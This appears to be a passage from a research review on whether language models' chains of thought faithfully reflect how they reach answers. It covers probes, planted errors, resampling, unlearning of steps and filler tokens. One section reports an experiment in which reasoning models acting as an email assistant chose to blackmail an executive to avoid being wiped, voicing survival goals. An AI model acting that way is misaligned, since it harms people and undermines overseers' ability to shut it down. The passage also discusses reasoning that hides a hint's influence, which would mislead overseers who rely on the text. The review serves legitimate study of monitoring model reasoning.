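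Their early-stopping experiment supports this. When they took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. Most of the later text was unnecessary, but some of it may have corrected errors.

A model's failure to disclose its confidence is still a problem for anyone who relies on the text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model's activations contained a well-calibrated estimate of its confidence, but the probability it stated was overconfident. The model's forecast was also largely settled before its reasoning began. The paper attributes the overconfidence more to inaccurate reporting than to a poor internal estimate.

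### Detecting motivated reasoning

To find text that hides the reason for an answer, researchers need to know what that reason was. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, supplied one by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on four benchmarks. A hint could be an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag naming the correct choice. They compared each answer with the one the model gave without a hint:

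| | Answer without the hint | Answer with a hint towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

A motivated and an aligned chain can look the same, because both argue for B. For the expert and tag hints, the researchers used a keyword search to remove chains that mentioned the hint. They then trained probes to identify the motivated cases from the activations just before the reasoning and just after it.

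Probes applied before the reasoning separated motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. They distinguished motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano, which was given the complete chain and told how the hint worked. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The activations therefore contained evidence of the hint's influence that GPT-5-nano did not detect in the text. However, GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger monitor might have narrowed the gap.

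This is closer to unfaithful post-hoc reasoning than anything in the comparison of probe and monitor on MMLU, because the hint changed the answer and the text gave other reasons for it. But the early probes do not prove that the model had already settled on the hinted option. They may have detected that it had low confidence in its own answer, which would make it more likely to follow a hint. An AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 also means that the probe ranked 18–35% of pairs in the wrong order, so the reasoning may have decided some cases.

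Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify which option the hint had named. In Qwen's MMLU chains with an expert's suggestion, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% of the time at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. If so, the hint could influence the answer again after the reasoning, and cutting off the text would not remove that influence.

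The model could still attend to the hint in the prompt throughout its reasoning, so the dip in the middle does not show that it had lost that information. This probe also read one token at a time, and such probes can miss information that an attention probe detects. On DeepSeek-R1, the single-token probe performed near chance on chains where the attention probe reached 88%. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the features their probes rely on cause the motivated answers, and they propose steering as a next step.

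## Tests that change the text: planted errors, resampling and removed steps

Truncation only removes text, so it can't show what a model would have done with different text. Experimenters can test that by planting an error in the chain of thought, having the model rewrite part of it many times, or erasing the information in a step from the model's knowledge.

A planted error tests different things depending on where it goes. Suppose a model has to price 12 boxes of 15 pens at £2 a pen. It writes that there are 180 pens and that they cost £360, then checks the result. The convergence point falls just before the check. Changing 180 to 190 tests whether the answer depends on the early steps. Changing the first stated answer to £350, with the early steps intact, tests whether the checking works. In both cases the model has to write a new continuation from the error onwards, because the original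 check mentions 360 and the model could copy it.

| Explanation of the unchanged answer | 180 pens changed to 190 | £360 changed to £350 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was pre-committed | £360 | £360, even if the model must answer at once |
| Early steps settled it, and the tail is a working check | £380, or £360 if the check finds the error | £350 if it must answer at once, £360 after the check |
| Early steps settled it, and the tail is inert | £380 | £350 with or without more text |

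Real models will blur these predictions. For example, a model that sees "180 pens" may redo the last multiplication while giving its answer.

If the model still answers £360 after reading 190, the result is ambiguous. The model may have corrected the error without mentioning it, or it may never have used that step.

### Mistakes in short chains

Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in chains of thought from the same eight benchmarks they used for truncation. A language model rewrote one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from there and answered. In the question about the Huhulians' TVs, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of its original 7.2%. It could easily have picked 7.2% again, since that is slightly nearer to 6%, so multiple-choice options can hide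 the effect of an error.

The AOC calculated over the position of the mistake was higher than the AOC for truncation, which uses the position of the cut, on all eight benchmarks. It was 0.52 compared with 0.44 on AQuA, and 0.07 compared with 0.02 on ARC (Easy).

Some of those answers may have changed only because the model sampled each new continuation at random. On AQuA, where the model was right 43% of the time, two independent chains will often disagree. Regenerating from the original sentence, without the mistake, would give a baseline rate of changed answers to subtract. The test may also understate how often a mistake changes the answer. Lanham and colleagues judged only that at least 80% of the planted sentences were plausible mistakes, and a sentence that isn't wrong gives the model no reason to change its answer.

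### Planted steps in reasoning models

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, adapted the test to long chains with backtracking. They tested six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on GPQA-Diamond and 88 factual MMLU questions. They inserted a false step near the start, in the middle or near the end of each chain, then let the model carry on. The step misstated the answer options, either by moving the letters to different options or by altering the option the model had chosen. It was presented either as a neutral check ("Let me check the options again") or as a supposed correction from a reliable outside source.

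They counted the outcome as faithful if the model explicitly rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. The table shows the percentage of faithful outcomes on GPQA-Diamond, averaged over the three positions.

| Model | Letters moved, neutral | Letters moved, as a correction | Option altered, neutral | Option altered, as a correction |
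|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29 | 40 | 54 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 46 | 63 | 55 | 66 |
| QwQ-32B | 40 | 69 | 54 | 69 |

In the remaining cases, the conclusion did not fit what the model had written about the inserted step. In one example, QwQ-32B had reached the answer "B) 19%" before the inserted step, which listed 19% under C. The model again answered "B) 19%" without mentioning the change. Xiong and colleagues class this as unfaithful, but the original question, with the correct letters, was still in the prompt. QwQ-32B may have referred back to the question and rejected the incorrect list without saying so, or it may not have used the list at all.

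The position of the misleading step also mattered. When models went along with it, it was more likely to change their conclusion if it came early. When they explicitly rejected it, they were better at returning to their original conclusion if it came late, perhaps because more correct reasoning came before it.

### A wrong conclusion at the end

In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues left the reasoning intact and added a wrong conclusion at the end. Sometimes this was a bare assertion, and sometimes GPT-4o-mini wrote a plausible argument for it. The model then either had to answer immediately or could write an explanation first. Comparing the two conditions separates an answer the model recovers at once from one it recovers by writing more. These are the percentages of answers that matched the bare wrong assertion:

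| Model and benchmark | Immediate answer | Answer after an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 77 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 40 | 17 |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMLU | 98 | 86 |

The 7-billion-parameter model usually repeated the wrong conclusion on GPQA-Diamond when it had to answer immediately, but seldom did so after writing an explanation. Text written after a candidate answer can therefore overturn it. The figures don't show how often the model returned to its original answer, because it could also have switched to a third option. More writing helped much less on the factual MMLU questions. A model can recheck a calculation, but it may have no way to check a remembered percentage.

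QwQ-32B rejected the assertion about equally often with and without an explanation. It may have held its own answer internally, or it may have given more weight to the long argument before the assertion than to one sentence that contradicted it. When a plausible argument accompanied the wrong conclusion, QwQ-32B's immediate answers matched that conclusion more often, in 28% of cases.

Models with more reinforcement learning followed the planted conclusion less often. After further reinforcement learning turned the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, its answers on MMLU matched the planted conclusion 50% of the time, down from 82%, averaged over all conditions. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a loss of faithfulness to the written reasoning, and it makes a model harder to control by editing its text. But they concede that ignoring a wrong conclusion can improve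 accuracy. A model that is good at checking its reasoning would also score badly on this measure.

### Does a stated answer drown out the steps?

Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the end of such a chain also corrupts the stated answer, which the model may just be copying. *The Last Word Often Wins* tests this with ready-made solutions to GSM8K problems. Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of the problems correctly after reading the intact solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third made no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%. Without the answer line, corrupting the last third only lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, which suggests that most of the earlier drop came from the corrupted answer rather than the corrupted reasoning.

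A further experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table gives the same model's accuracy:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line had the larger effect, although 40% of answers were still correct when correct steps were followed by a wrong answer line. Larger models copied the line less often. In one version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong final line in 59% of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. Position also mattered, as Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header above the question instead.

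The small models Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B apparently needed their steps to find the answer, even though they would later follow a false answer line over correct steps. When the 3B model wrote its own chains and had to answer early, it was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full chain. The 7B model improved similarly. Copying a stated answer therefore does not mean that a model had the answer before it wrote the steps.

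Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, seem to find the opposite. They also gave models finished chains, but removed every sentence that declared an answer. Accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks fell by at most about half a percentage point. As they cut more text from the end, accuracy fell roughly linearly. If the models had been copying a final statement, accuracy would have dropped suddenly when that statement was removed.

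The set-ups differ in ways that largely explain the conflict:

- Wang and Wei deleted the stated answer, while the most striking results in *The Last Word Often Wins* come from replacing it with a wrong one. Without an answer line, a model can work from the steps. With a wrong one, it has to choose between the line and the steps. Qwen 2.5-3B also did well when the line was simply missing.
- Wang and Wei used newer models, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and chains that language models had written. Those chains may discuss the options at length, so they can still point to the answer after the declarations are gone.
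- Most of the tests in *The Last Word Often Wins* need a number as the answer, while Wang and Wei's deletion test offers options to recognise.

Not every model in *The Last Word Often Wins* did well without a stated answer. Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27% when a neutral sentence replaced the answer line. With a different replacement sentence it fell to 6%, mostly because the model put a minus sign in front of its answers, so the size of the drop depended partly on the wording of the replacement.

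Wang and Wei also shuffled the chains. In one pairing of models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy was 49.9% without a chain, 84.2% with the original chain, 83.5% with its sentences in random order and 69.6% with all its words in random order. On hard mathematics problems, the same pairing scored 11.8% without a chain, 72.3% with the original, 70.8% with shuffled sentences and 36.8% with shuffled words. A model reading a finished chain can evidently use it as a collection of clues without following the argument from start to finish. So even if a prefix is enough to produce the final answer, the model may not have followed its logic. This applies only to reading a chain, because a model writing one can only build on steps it has already written.

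Researchers who plant errors should check whether the text they alter includes a stated answer. The numbers that Scalena and colleagues altered after the commitment boundary may have included one.

### Regenerating the rest of the chain

Instead of forcing an answer at the cut, resampling lets the model continue from there many times, each time with a different random continuation. Here is an invented example of two chains, each continued 100 times from the end of step 2:

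| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer after step 2 | D | D |
| Final answer of the original chain | D | D |
| New continuations that end on D | 99 | 64 |
| New continuations that end on B | 1 | 36 |

Truncation gives the same result for both chains, but resampling shows that chain 1 had practically settled on D, while more than a third of chain 2's continuations overturned it. With 100 continuations, the 64% that kept D has a margin of error of about 9 points. A working check should also confirm a correct D nearly every time, so chain 1's result does not mean that its checks had no effect.

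The same method can measure the effect of a single sentence. *Thought Anchors* compares continuations that include the sentence with continuations that start just before it. Some continuations in the second group will begin by paraphrasing the sentence, so the researchers keep only those whose first sentence differs enough in meaning. Suppose 90 of 100 continuations with the sentence reach the correct answer. Of 100 continuations that start just before it, 40 begin with a paraphrase, and 36 of those reach the correct answer. Of the other 60, 15 do. With the filter, the sentence raises accuracy from 25% to 90%, or 65 points. Without the filter, the comparison would be 51% against 90%, and the sentence would look much less important.

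The researchers applied this to 20 chains by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which led it to the correct answer, 19 (the leading digit needs only three bits). Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had only stated a plan and could not yet give the result.

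Overall, the most important sentences were calculations when measured by forced answers, but plans and moments of doubt or backtracking when measured by resampling. Forced answers can therefore show late convergence even when an early decision had made the later calculation almost inevitable.

*Thought Anchors* also uses a stricter test, counting an answer as settled only when more than 98% of continuations give it. The researchers excluded all text after that point, so their findings about backtracking apply to sentences written before the answer settled and provide little evidence about a "Wait" that comes afterward.

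### Ideas that come back, and edits that don't fit

If an experimenter removes a sentence, the model may express the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing, and called this number the idea's resilience. They then measured the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

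In one of their tests, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes chose blackmail. In their chains of thought, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and their absence hardly changed the decision. The researchers suggest that these statements were closer to post-hoc rationalisation than to causes, but caution that this is not definitive evidence about what drives the model internally.

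Plans to blackmail had a larger effect, but the method partly guarantees this. It keeps only continuations in which no such plan ever appears, and in those the model has probably decided to do something else. The method therefore selects continuations by something close to their outcome.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether artificial edits give reliable results. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and the like into the chains. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other chains barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, but sentences the model itself had produced at that point during resampling sometimes eliminated blackmail. So an edit that doesn't fit the surrounding text may have little effect even if the model's own reasoning matters a great deal.

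This finding may not carry over to mathematics. The researchers also checked whether the text right after an insertion responded to it. In the blackmail chains, 24.5% of handwritten sentences got no response, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. On mathematics problems, the order reversed, with no response to 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the model's own. Planted errors in a calculation may therefore be a fairer test than planted doubts about a decision.

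Finally, Macar and colleagues used resampling to examine chains in which a hint had changed the answer without being mentioned. They moved the opening of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continue. The longer the opening, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They therefore describe the reasoning as nudged, with the hint biasing many small choices. For instance, "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains with a hint. The experiment shows that the text was enough to pass on the hint's influence. It doesn't rule out that the original model had already decided, because a one-sided argument written after a decision could shift the answer of a model without the hint just as gradually.

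### Erasing what a step says

The information in a deleted step may still be stored in the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove it from the model. For each step, they trained a copy of the model for five rounds to make the step's content words less likely, changing only the parts of the network thought to store facts. They then asked the question again without a chain of thought. If erasing at least one step changed the answer, they counted the chain as faithful.

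They used only questions to which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. For these questions, truncation at cut 0 shows no influence of the reasoning, so by the argument from an unchanged answer, the whole chain would be post-hoc. The table shows how often, in percent, the answer changed after they erased a step and after they planted a mistake as Lanham and colleagues did.

| Model | ARC (Challenge), step erased | ARC (Challenge), mistake planted | StrategyQA, step erased | StrategyQA, mistake planted |
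|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 | 16 | 31 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 31 | 71 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 32 | 48 | 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 | 28 | 22 | 50 |

In 12 of 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, erasing a step changed more answers than planting a mistake did. This is direct evidence against premise 4 of the truncation argument. In many chains that looked unnecessary, at least one step contained information that the model relied on even when it answered without writing any reasoning.

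Some of these changes may be side effects. Erasing a step from Llama 3 8B left 98.3% of its answers to other ARC (Challenge) questions unchanged. If each erasure had a 1.7% chance of changing the answer by accident, a chain of five steps would have about an 8% chance of at least one such change, which is far below the measured 40% but not negligible. A step can also state the answer. Erasing "so the answer is copper" makes "copper" less likely, whatever reasons the model had for choosing it.

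Tutek and colleagues give three possible explanations for an answer that stays the same after erasure: the erasure failed, the model had another way to reach the answer, or the chain was unfaithful. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound. They also used only questions in ordinary language, because facts are easier to erase than the ability to do arithmetic. Zaman and Srivastava later used the same test on chains that did not mention a hint. Like Tutek and colleagues, they could apply it only where the answers with and without reasoning matched.

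Filler tokens remove the content of a chain but keep its length. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA when the rows were long. The extra tokens alone don't explain why reasoning helps. But the model was unlikely to have learned to compute over dots, and Wang and Wei cite work in which meaningless filler did replace reasoning on some synthetic tasks. A model might also do hidden work while it writes real words. In a separate test for messages hidden in the wording, Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrased chains led to similar accuracy.

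### Costs and confounds

| Test | Work for one chain | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | one edit and one new continuation per position | the model may correct the error silently or never use the step |
| Planted wrong answer | one edit, then an immediate answer and a longer one | the model may copy the last stated answer |
| Resampling | about 100 continuations per sentence | the removed idea may return, and filtering it out selects unusual continuations |
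| Erasing a step | five rounds of training per step | the erasure may be incomplete or damage other knowledge |
| Filler tokens | one short answer per length of filler | the text is unlike anything the model normally reads |

Resampling generates by far the most text of these tests. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, each on average half as long as the chain, one chain would take about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for research, not for monitoring models as they run. Testing whether a single unchanged answer had settled takes far fewer tokens, because the experimenter only has to regenerate from one cut. For a cut halfway through a chain of that length, 100 continuations would take about 210,000 tokens.
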